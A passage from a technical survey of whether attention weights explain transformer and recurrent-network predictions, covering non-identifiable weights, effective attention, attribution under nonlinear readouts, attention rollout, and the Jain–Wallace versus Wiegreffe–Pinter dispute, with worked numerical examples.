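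Suppose the other tokens have an average value of 1 and the sink has a value of −0.2. With a sink weight of 0.9, the output is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.08. Treating the sink's value as zero would give 0.1, which has the wrong sign. The output reaches zero at a sink weight of about 0.83, and at a weight of 1 it is −0.2. *Contribution Weights* (2026), an analysis that includes LLaMA and Qwen models, makes the general point that the output is not smallest in magnitude when the sink has all the weight, so the sink is not simply a suppressor.

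A short vector can also carry useful structure, and a reader who dismisses a contribution because it is short may overlook that structure. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which covers models that handle several media, reports that strengthening each head's output along the direction of the sink's value vector consistently improved performance.

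Differences in the lengths of value vectors are fairly easy to remove. Bricken and Pehlevan trained two GPT-2 models, one of which rescaled every value vector to length 1 before the weighted sum, and the two models had almost identical training performance. In the rescaled model, a weight of 0.3 adds a vector of length 0.3 to the sum. This makes the weights easier to compare, but the vectors can still cancel each other out or push the prediction in opposite directions.

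### Different weights with the same output

If three tokens have single-entry value vectors of 1, 2 and 3, attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 also give 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, even though the middle token's weight has dropped from 0.6 to 0. Softmax can't produce an exact zero, but it can produce 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, which also give 2. Later layers receive the same number in each case, so the prediction is the same too.

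Changing the weights from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.5, 0, 0.5) adds 0.3 × (1, −2, 1). The entries of (1, −2, 1) sum to zero, so the weights still sum to 1. Multiplied by the values 1, 2 and 3, the entries also sum to zero (1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 0), so the output stays the same.

Brunner and colleagues proved the general case. Suppose that a query has n weights and that each value vector has d entries. A change c₁ to cₙ leaves the output alone and keeps the total weight at 1 if

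c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ = 0

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ = 0

The first line represents d equations, one for each entry of the value vectors, and the second line adds one more. There are n unknowns, and each linear equation removes at most one degree of freedom, so at least n − d − 1 independent directions of change remain. Softmax weights are all positive, so they stay positive after a small enough step in any of these directions.

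According to *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021), the standard version of BERT accepts up to 512 tokens and has value vectors of 64 entries in each head. For a 512-token text, each query's attention weights can therefore change in at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent directions without changing the head's output. BERT's hidden states have 768 entries, but this doesn't lower the number, because a head receives only the 64-entry value vector from each token. For texts of up to 65 tokens, the formula doesn't guarantee any such directions, and the weights are unique unless the value vectors happen to be related. With 4,000 tokens and value vectors of 128 entries, there would be at least 3,871 directions.

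The weights can move in each direction only until one of them reaches zero, so small weights leave little room. In the three-token example, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) can move anywhere between (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) without changing the output, while the more concentrated (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) can move only between (0.97, 0.03, 0) and (0.985, 0, 0.015). Dense attention therefore tends to be more ambiguous as well as harder to read. Researchers in the dispute over attention as explanation looked for such alternative weights in trained networks, and the algebra shows why long texts should have many.

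### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues responded by splitting each row of attention weights into two orthogonal parts. One part gives zero when multiplied by the value vectors, so it has no effect on the output, and they discard it. They call the remainder effective attention.

For the values 1, 2 and 3, the remainder is the row's projection onto (1, 2, 3). Both (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) become about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which still gives an output of 2. The new numbers add up to 0.86 instead of 1, and in other cases some are negative. They can also be far from the weights the head computed. If the head put all its weight on the middle token, effective attention would still give the largest number to the third token, because that token has the largest value.

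On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, BERT's effective attention was identical to the original weights for passages shorter than 64 tokens, and correlated less with them as passages grew longer. The original weights had a large peak at the separator in the middle layers and a sharp peak at punctuation in the last few layers, but effective attention had neither. Kobayashi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the separator from the lengths of its vectors.

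The methods agree here because a weight on a value vector of length zero has no effect, so effective attention discards it. In a text of 50 tokens, effective attention normally keeps the whole weight on any nonzero vector, however short, while the measure of Kobayashi and colleagues shrinks the weight in proportion to the vector's length.

### Can a head produce the alternatives?

In their proof, Brunner and colleagues assume that the weights can be changed freely, but a head has to compute them from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) argued in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that this constraint rules out many of the alternative weights.

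If queries and keys have 64 entries each, the table of scores has a rank of at most 64, so every row is a combination of the same 64 or fewer rows, however long the text is. A different table of weights counts as an alternative only if some table of scores within this limit could produce it. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on film reviews and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 random alternatives that left the output unchanged, then worked back to the scores each would need. The rank of every score table exceeded the limit, so the head could not have produced any of these alternatives.

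This shows that the original proof is incomplete, not that the weights are unique. Tables drawn at random almost never have a low rank, so a random search would miss reachable alternatives even if there were many. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that alternatives within the limit do exist for the raw scores, before softmax. For the weights after softmax, they only postulate that such alternatives are hard to construct, and accept that the weights may still not be unique.

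Counting degrees of freedom suggests that a head can usually produce other attention weights that give the same outputs. For a text of 128 tokens, the head's queries and keys contain 2 × 128 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. About 4,160 of these are redundant, because different queries and keys can give exactly the same weights. Keeping every output fixed imposes 128 × 64 = 8,192 conditions, which leaves about 4,030 degrees of freedom. There would be 8,064 without the limit on the scores, so the limit roughly halves the freedom in this case.

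These alternatives all require different queries and keys. A trained network with fixed parameters computes only one table for a given text, and anyone can print it. The algebra only rules out recovering that table from the output.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also redesigned the heads to make the weights unique for longer texts. They enlarged each value vector from 64 to 512 entries and added the heads' outputs together instead of placing them end to end. On film reviews, this made the weights unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. Beyond that, some value vectors were combinations of others, perhaps because long texts contain many related words.

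The redesign rarely lowered accuracy on the ten classification datasets. With 64-entry keys, it raised accuracy on IMDB from 80.3% to 87.7%, although the larger value vectors also gave the model more parameters. With single-entry keys, the redesigned model scored 88.8% and the ordinary model 88.4%. Tasks that a one-layer model can do this well with single-entry keys need little from attention, so the results are weak evidence about whether the design would work in a large language model without losing accuracy.

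### Projecting to a unique set of weights

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, also use a projection but require the weights to still add up to 1. They call the result efficient attention. The projection removes only components that affect neither the output nor the total. In the three-token example, it removes any component along (1, −2, 1). Both (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) then become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which adds up to 1 and gives an output of 2. All attention weights with the same output have the same projection, so the result is unique.

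They also claim to prove that the projected weights are never negative, which would make every row a probability distribution, but this is false in general. With the same values, weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) project to about (0.758, 0.333, −0.092). These add up to 1 and preserve the output of 1.15, but the third is negative. Brunner and colleagues had mentioned another option, choosing the proper distribution that gives the same output and has the smallest sum of squares. Here that would be (0.85, 0.15, 0). They doubted that such weights would be easy to interpret, because the weights can include parts that don't affect the output.

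Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on four text classification datasets, using the small architectures from the earlier dispute rather than modern transformers. Replacing the original weights with the projected ones typically changed predictions by only 0.02 to 0.03. In exact arithmetic the predictions would not change at all, so this result mainly checks the calculation and is not evidence that the projected weights identify the words responsible for a prediction.

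A unique projection also loses information about the head. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) give the same output only while the values stay at 1, 2 and 3. If the middle value rises to 3 and the weights stay fixed, the outputs become 2.6 and 2. The projected weights, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), would give 2.33, which matches neither. Naim and Asher themselves hold that a faithful explanation must support claims about what would have happened if something had been different. For a change in one token's value vector, the weights the head computed give the right answer, even though nobody can recover them from its output.

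## Why layers after attention make attribution hard

Swanson and colleagues' second objection is that the layers after attention could make it impossible to divide a prediction among the words, even if each hidden state stood for a single word and no other attention weights gave the same output. How serious this objection is depends mostly on the readout.

### Linear readouts

A linear readout multiplies each entry of the attention output by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. When the values are single numbers, each position therefore contributes

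attention weight × value × readout coefficient

and the contributions add up to the score, apart from a constant. With longer value vectors, the position's contribution is the sum of this product over all the entries. Only the readout coefficients are constant, while the weights and values change from text to text, so the split is exact for one text but says little about the next.

Classifiers usually finish by converting the score into a probability with a nonlinear function. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) shows that a two-class text classifier passes the sum of the words' contributions through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, "thunder", "lightning" and "room" contributed 1.00, −0.33 and 0.17, for a score of 0.84 and a probability of about 0.70. Removing the contribution from "thunder" would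 lower the probability to 0.46. If the readout also added a constant of 4, removing the same contribution would lower the probability only from 0.992 to 0.979.

The sigmoid is a mild problem for attribution. It increases with the score, so it preserves the sign and order of the contributions, and anyone who wants an exact split can explain the score instead of the probability.

### A readout with a threshold

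Nonlinear layers before the final score make attribution even harder. Suppose three words, A, B and C, have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 2, 2 and −1. They contribute 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2 to the attention output, for a total of 1.4. The next layer subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero, as a ReLU unit does, so it outputs max(0, 1.4 − 1) = 0.4.

There are several reasonable ways to credit the three words with this 0.4:

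| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gradient × contribution | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Fall in output when the term is dropped | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value | 0.233 | 0.233 | −0.067 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.286 | 0.171 | −0.057 | 0.4 |

The gradient is 1 here, because a small change in the sum changes the output by the same amount. Multiplying the contributions by the gradient therefore leaves them unchanged, and they add up to 1.4 although the total to attribute is only 0.4.

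Dropping a term without rescaling the other weights gives a different result. Dropping A lowers the sum to 0.4, and dropping B lowers it to 0.8. Both sums are below the threshold, so dropping either term reduces the output to zero. Dropping C raises the output to 0.6.

A term's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding it, across all possible orders of adding the terms. Adding A raises the output by 0.6 in one of the six orders (B, A, C), by 0.4 in the two where A comes last, and not at all in the other three, for an average of 0.233. B has the same Shapley value. Integrated gradients scales all the contributions up from zero together and credits each one with what it adds along the way. The output stays at zero until the sum reaches 1, about 71% of the way, so each term gets credit for only the last 29% of its contribution.

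Two of these rules give A and B equal credit, although A has the larger weight, because the output needs both of them to clear the threshold. The last two rules disagree even though both satisfy completeness, meaning that each rule's shares add up to the change in output from a reference point (here zero). If the readout were linear and dropping a term meant setting its contribution to zero, all the rules except the raw weights would give 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2.

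Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every rule of this kind depends on choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and what reference to compare the input with. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. So more computing power won't settle which row of the table is correct, because the rows measure different things.

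Attention weights are not equivalent to any of these rules either. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention weights cannot be the Shapley values of any game if one input receives more attention than another.

### Where the nonlinear layers are in a matching model

The attention baseline that Swanson and colleagues used was the decomposable attention model of Parikh and colleagues, which compares two sentences in three steps. F, G and H are small feed-forward networks:

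| Step | Computation | Nonlinear parts |
|---|---|---|
| Attend | Score each word pair with F, apply softmax by row and by column, and blend word vectors with the weights | F and softmax |
| Compare | Apply G to each word together with its blended counterpart | G |
| Aggregate | Add up the comparisons for each sentence and apply H to the two sums | H |

In the basic version, the value vectors are word vectors passed through a linear map. Unlike the vectors in recurrent networks and transformers, they contain no information from neighbouring words, so any trouble with attribution comes from the later layers. Swanson and colleagues added an encoder before the attention step, which reintroduced some mixing between words on e-SNLI, where the spans were words in context.

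F and softmax help produce the weights, but once the weights are given, they don't make the blend harder to split. Attribution becomes hard at G, which receives "sunny" along with a blend of "thunder", "lightning" and "room". One of G's units might respond only when the blend contains enough of both "thunder" and "lightning", as with A and B above. The effect of one link then depends on the other links and on the word "sunny".

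Because H is a feed-forward network followed by a linear layer, a label's score does not split exactly among the words of the two sentences. The addition in the aggregate step does not cause this. If H were linear, the score would split exactly by word, because every word has one comparison vector, but it would still not split among the links within a comparison.

The score for "sunny" and "thunder" enters both softmaxes, so the same link affects the prediction twice, through the counterpart of "sunny" and through the counterpart of "thunder". In the earlier example, the pair had a weight of 0.50 by row and 0.77 by column, so no single entry describes the link's effect on the prediction.

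This small model had 382,000 parameters and an accuracy of 86.3% on SNLI, the dataset e-SNLI builds on. Parikh and colleagues describe it as fully decomposable with respect to the input text. That is true of the computation up to the aggregate step, but it doesn't imply that the prediction is decomposable.

The objection also applies to Swanson and colleagues' own classification models, which use the alignment to select text and then feed the result to a shallow network, much as the baseline does. It doesn't apply to their ranking models, which take the score directly from the transport plan.

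### Weights without signs

Attention weights also can't show whether a word supported the prediction or counted against it. Softmax weights are always positive, but the sign of a word's contribution depends on its value and the layers above. For example, C has a weight of 0.2 but lowers the output. This problem occurs even with a linear readout, though nonlinear layers make the sign harder to recover.

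*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this misleads. The test takes the input with the largest score in an explanation, removes or masks it, and checks how the probability of the predicted class changes. If the input's score was positive but the probability rises without it, the test counts a violation. For one restaurant-style review that a model classified as negative, attention gave positive scores to both "good service" and "horrible garbage", as though both had supported that classification.

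They ran the test on nine datasets and averaged over three ways of removing an input. The figures below are the shares of violations, so lower is better:

| Explanation | Non-transformer models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weight × length of value vector | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Weight × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

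The gradient in the last row measures how the prediction responds to a small change in the weight. With a linear readout, that response is exactly the value times the coefficient, so weight × gradient equals the word's contribution, sign included. Its good result in the simpler models is therefore expected. Multiplying by lengths helps much less because lengths are always positive.

In the transformers, the top attention weight was hardly more reliable than a random score. The transformer column covers only two models, VisualBERT and LXMERT, both answering questions about images, while the other column is mostly about text. The difference in tasks may therefore explain part of the gap between the columns. Adding nonlinear layers to the simpler models tested the objection more directly. On two sets of reviews, violations became more frequent with more layers under almost every explanation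 method.

The missing sign doesn't account for all of the violations. Liu and colleagues also multiplied the weights by only the sign of the gradient, or only its size:

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

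Using only the size leaves every score positive, yet it reduced violations slightly more than using the sign did, and much more on AG News. This is probably because it picks a different word. A word can have a large weight but almost no effect, and the direction of that small effect may be close to chance. Attention weights thus seem to fail this test both because they lack a sign and because they pick out words that matter little.

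The sign test is also too strict for readers who treat a weight only as a measure of importance, since a high weight on a word that lowered the probability wouldn't mislead them. But people who ask why a model called a review negative usually want to know which words pushed it toward that label. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't catch the problem because they average over many words. On some models, raw attention scored well on sufficiency while violating the sign test about 40% of the time.

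### Attention compared with gradients and LIME

Softmax is itself nonlinear, so a word's effect is not always its contribution even when the readout is linear. A word supplies a value, but it also competes for weight. If C disappears from the text, softmax gives its weight to A and B, whose weights become 0.625 and 0.375. The attention output rises from 1.4 to 2.0, a change of 0.6, although C's contribution was only −0.2. In general, for a word with weight a and value v, and an attention output of c,

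fall in attention output when the word is removed = a(v − c) / (1 − a)

A word whose value equals the average can therefore disappear without any effect, however much weight it had.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the consequences for a small classifier of film reviews. It has one attention layer with several heads, a linear readout and no ReLU units or residual connections. They derived formulas for what two other kinds of explanation would report about it. For a single head, the gradient with respect to the vector of word t is

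aₜ W_vᵀw + aₜ (w·vₜ − w·c) W_kᵀq / √d_k

where w holds the readout coefficients, q is the query, and W_v and W_k are the matrices that turn word vectors into values and keys. The part before the plus sign is the effect of changing what the word supplies, and the rest is the effect of changing how much weight it attracts. The rest vanishes if the word's value has the same readout as the average, just as in the removal formula.

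Both parts are proportional to the attention weight, which helps explain why gradients and weights often correlate in models like this one. But the other factors, which a table of weights leaves out, can reverse the sign or reduce the result to zero.

LIME replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues proved that its score for a word is approximately

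1.5 × (the word's contribution − the placeholder's contribution in the same place)

averaged over the heads. If the readout ignores a word's value, the attention weight drops out of the word's own contribution, whatever its size. The formula also exposes a weakness of LIME. A word gets a score near zero if it contributes about as much as the placeholder, so the choice of placeholder affects the explanation.

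They conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights alone. The formulas support this for their model but don't show that attention is useless there. With a linear readout, one can compute the exact contributions from the attention weights, values and coefficients, without LIME.

The analysis also leaves out the nonlinear layers that Swanson and colleagues complained about. Lopardo and colleagues did train a six-layer classifier and compared its first-layer attention with LIME on one review. The correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 when they ignored the signs. They attribute the minus sign to the model classifying the review as negative. One review is not enough to show how the relationship between attention and LIME changes with depth.

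### Residual connections and normalisation

In a transformer, residual connections add the output of each attention step and each feed-forward network to the vector it received. The final vector at a position is therefore the original word vector plus the output of every attention head and feed-forward network. This seems to restore the linear case, since a linear readout of a sum equals the sum of the readouts of its parts. Researchers call this decomposition direct logit attribution (a logit is a score before it becomes a probability).

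Normalisation makes it harder to attribute a score to separate parts of the vector. Before the readout, most transformers subtract the mean of the vector's entries and divide by their standard deviation, which depends on all the parts together. If one part would add 2 to a score without the division and the standard deviation is 4, it ends up adding 0.5. If removing a different part lowers the standard deviation to 2, the same part adds 1. Holding the divisor fixed accounts exactly for the original calculation but may wrongly predict the effect of removing a part.

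Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed this obstacle by taking the normalisation layers out of every GPT-2 model. Prediction loss rose only slightly, by 0.03 in GPT-2 XL, the largest. Without these layers, direct logit attribution measures each part's direct effect exactly. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what an intervention would do, became no more accurate, so normalisation is evidently not the main source of that method's errors.

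Attention heads can also affect the prediction indirectly. A head in layer 3 can add almost nothing directly to the final score but still matter a great deal because a head in layer 9 uses its output. Tracing these indirect effects requires assigning credit back through softmax and the feed-forward networks, and there is again no unique rule for doing this.

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, show how much the rule can matter. They gave 100 prompts to GPT-2 small, each naming two people and stopping just before saying who receives something. If Alice and Bob go shopping and Bob hands over a drink, the right continuation is "Alice". They then passed the credit for that name back to the input words. The recipient's name came out as the most important word on between 1% and 97% of prompts, depending on which of six versions of their method they used.

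The lowest scores, 1% to 21%, came from three versions that traced credit only through the keys. Chen and colleagues attribute these scores to the missing routes through queries and values, so they are not quite a fair example of reasonable rules disagreeing. The three versions that used all the routes scored 51%, 64% and 97%. Excluding the marker that opens the text, which works as an attention sink, raised all three to 98% or 99%, so those rules differed mainly in how much credit they gave the sink.

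Even the fuller versions rest on conventions, such as giving keys, queries and values a third of the credit each. Chen and colleagues chose which version to use in their later experiments partly by how well it recovered the expected name in a task whose mechanism researchers had already worked out. A prediction nobody understands yet has no known answer to check against. Attribution graphs, a newer approach, use extra trained networks to make these routes easier to follow.

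### Attention rollout

A much simpler way to deal with stacked layers uses only the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, call it attention rollout. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the resulting table with the residual connection in equal parts, and multiplies the tables of successive layers together. The mixing step is

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

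where A is the averaged attention table and I is the identity matrix, which links every position to itself with a weight of 1. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the multiplication in terms of paths. Multiply the weights along each path from an input word to a position in a later layer, then add up the paths.

Take a two-word text, "not good", and two layers. In layer 1, "not" puts 0.2 of its attention on itself and "good" puts 0.6 on "not". In layer 2, "not" divides its attention equally between the two positions. After mixing, the weights on "not" in layer 1 become 0.6 and 0.3, and in layer 2 the position of "not" has 0.75 on itself and 0.25 on "good". Two paths lead back to the input word "not":

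0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.45 + 0.075 = 0.525

Rollout therefore assigns 52.5% of the final state at "not" to the word itself and the remaining 47.5% to "good".

The equal mix is an assumption. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) writes the mix as (1 − α)I + αA, with rollout as the case α = ½. If attention supplied a tenth of each update, the share of "not" would be 87.7% instead of 52.5%. With no residual connection, it would be 40%. In a real network, the proportion depends on the lengths of the vectors and differs between layers and positions.

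Rollout also assumes that words combine linearly in proportion to the attention weights, which leaves out the value vectors, the differences between heads, and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention passes information along, and notes that normalisation and feed-forward networks add nonlinear transformations. Since every entry in the product is positive or zero, rollout also can't show whether a word counts for or against a prediction. In Liu and colleagues' violation test, it failed 43.4% of the time on transformers, compared with 45.4% for raw attention.

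Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token, recorded how the probability of the right answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention of the token used for classification. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout.

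Raw attention in the first layer already scored 0.69, so looking only at that layer would have worked almost as well as rollout on this task. Rollout performed poorly on DistilBERT, a pretrained model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews. In the last layer, its correlation with gradients was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from the final state to each input word. It reached 0.70 on the verb task and 0.14 on DistilBERT. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky later showed that attention flows, unlike attention weights, are Shapley values, at least within a layer. But these Shapley values divide up the flow through the attention graph, not the model's prediction, so the result doesn't show whether the flow matches what the later layers did.

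The method used to combine attention across layers can affect the results more than the choice of model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared language models and found that each method gave similar results across models, but rollout had almost no correlation with average or maximum attention (r² of at most 0.054).

### Effects that can be measured without a unique split

Nonlinear layers rule out a unique way of dividing a prediction into shares, but we can still measure what a particular change does. Dropping A from the sum lowers the output by 0.4, whichever row of the table someone prefers. Sarpong and Commey likewise distinguish an attribution, which divides up one prediction, from a causal effect, which is the change that follows an intervention. Most attribution methods give causal effects only under assumptions that people rarely state.

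With a nonlinear readout, a short list of numbers can no longer summarise the effects of all the interventions. Three words give eight combinations to keep or drop. If the readout is linear, three numbers predict the output for all eight. With the threshold, A and B each give 0 alone but 0.6 together, and no fixed shares for A and B can reproduce all three outputs. For the 637 active sentence pairs in an average comparison of news articles, the number of combinations has 192 digits. Density and nonlinearity together therefore make attribution much harder than either does alone, because a sparse alignment leaves few enough combinations to test.

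A small readout can still be part of the explanation. Someone who knows that the contributions are 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2, and that the next layer subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero, can predict all eight outcomes without dividing up the 0.4. This is a reasonable defence of the shallow networks that Swanson and colleagues allowed on top of an alignment, provided they are small enough for a person to follow, but it does not extend to dozens of transformer layers.

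*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines an attribution as faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions. First, the attribution's scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance. Second, the model's training must have prepared it for the altered inputs or internal states. The attention weights of A and B fail the first condition for removals, because the weights differ while the effects of removing A and B are equal. The removal scores meet that condition for single removals but not for pairs. They would predict a fall of 0.8 when both A and B are removed, but the output can fall by only 0.4.

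Swanson and colleagues were therefore right that it is hard to attribute a prediction to an alignment when heavily nonlinear layers follow, if attribution means assigning each link its share of the prediction. But their conclusion that attention-based models lack fidelity is too broad. An attention table could still be faithful for a limited set of changes, though this has to be tested for each model. The second condition makes such tests hard to design. If the attention weights are edited by hand and the rest of the network is left alone, the later layers can receive an attention output unlike any they received in training, and their response may then reveal little about how they process ordinary text.

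## The dispute over whether attention is explanation

In 2019, researchers on both sides of the dispute edited attention weights by hand in this way. They mostly used small recurrent text classifiers, in which a single attention step feeds a linear readout. These networks lack most of the nonlinear layers that Swanson and colleagues objected to, so the trouble with their weights must have another source, such as hidden states that mix information from different words. None of the three main studies tested the decomposable attention model that Swanson and colleagues used as a baseline.

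### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, the weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained bidirectional LSTMs to classify texts, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and answer questions. For comparison, they trained "averaging" networks that process each word separately before the attention step.

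They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out, which removes a word and records how much the prediction changes. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words and subtracts the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently from the share they order the same way. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0 means that they agree on half. These are some of the averages:

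| Dataset and prediction | Gradients, recurrent network | Gradients, averaging network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Hospital notes, no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Over all the datasets, the correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent networks and from 0.48 to 0.84 for averaging ones.

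Part of this contrast comes from the method, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. In an averaging network with fixed weights, a word affects the output only through its own value, so its gradient is proportional to its weight. But leave-one-out lets the weights adjust, and it gave a similar contrast, with correlations about 0.375 higher for averaging networks. As Jain and Wallace suspected, the difference therefore probably comes from the recurrent encoder, which mixes words before the attention step.

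A long text also contains many irrelevant words, and their order in either ranking is mostly noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that the same noise should affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, τ was over 0.2 higher between those two than between attention and leave-one-out. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words.

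Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), who criticized the study in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found this part of it convincing. Others have since questioned whether explanation methods should have to agree with each other. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and three other methods, and found only slight agreement among any of them. If respected methods disagree this much, attention's disagreement with one of them can't show that attention is wrong.

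That is a good reason not to treat gradients as ground truth, which Jain and Wallace didn't do. But people often want to know what the model would have predicted without a given word, and leave-one-out measures this directly. An attention table that correlates with leave-one-out at 0.3 is a poor guide to the answer, however well other methods correlate with it.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

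Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping the hidden states and the readout fixed. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the positions 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. In one negative film review, the network put a large weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed this probability by 0.006. Across the datasets, they found many texts where one word had a large weight but shuffling made little difference.

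They also searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that leave the prediction almost unchanged. For a single alternative, the search is

maximise JSD(new weights, original weights)

subject to TVD(new prediction, original prediction) ≤ ε

The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two classes, it equals the change in the probability of either class. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for two identical sets of weights and about 0.69 when no position has weight in both sets. Changing two weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives a JSD of about 0.37.

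The search often came close to the maximum. For the review above, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either is misleading. Sharply peaked weights were only slightly harder to replace than evenly spread ones.

Hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed those predictions a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved them. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply if the network doesn't attend to them. Results for notes without such words were similar to those for the other datasets.

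### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to what Jain and Wallace inferred from the altered weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the encoder and the readout. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and searched for adversarial weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained network would produce those weights. They had acknowledged that the attention component might be unlikely to produce them.

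Such a search also has a great deal of freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the model combines 179 weights into a single score, and the algebra of interchangeable weights already implies that many other combinations give the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that people offer attention scores as "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

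This reply works if the alternative weights succeed because the text is redundant. Suppose a review contains two damning sentences, either of which would be enough for a negative verdict. Weights on either sentence then give a true but partial explanation. Jain and Wallace would want the model to highlight both, though they accept that some people may be satisfied with one.

But the alternative weights can also succeed because every hidden state already contains the sentiment of the whole review. Tutek and Šnajder found that the hidden state at a single position in such networks is often almost enough to classify the text. Moving the weight to "was" may then leave the output unchanged because the hidden state there has absorbed the sentiment of neighbouring words, and a reader learns nothing from seeing "was" highlighted. Jain and Wallace report that weights worked better as explanations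 in averaging networks, which can't spread evidence between words, so absorbed context probably explains much of their result. In that case, the reply about multiple explanations doesn't justify treating a plot of weights on words as an explanation.

Papers still cite the reply to justify showing attention scores. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, cites it to support showing scores for the sentences of a legal case. The paper also checks how predictions change when the highest-scoring sentences are removed, which is better evidence than the reply's argument alone.

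### Uniform weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that keep the attention component connected to the rest of the network. They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, by training networks whose weights were equal for every position. These are the F1 scores:

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
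| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |

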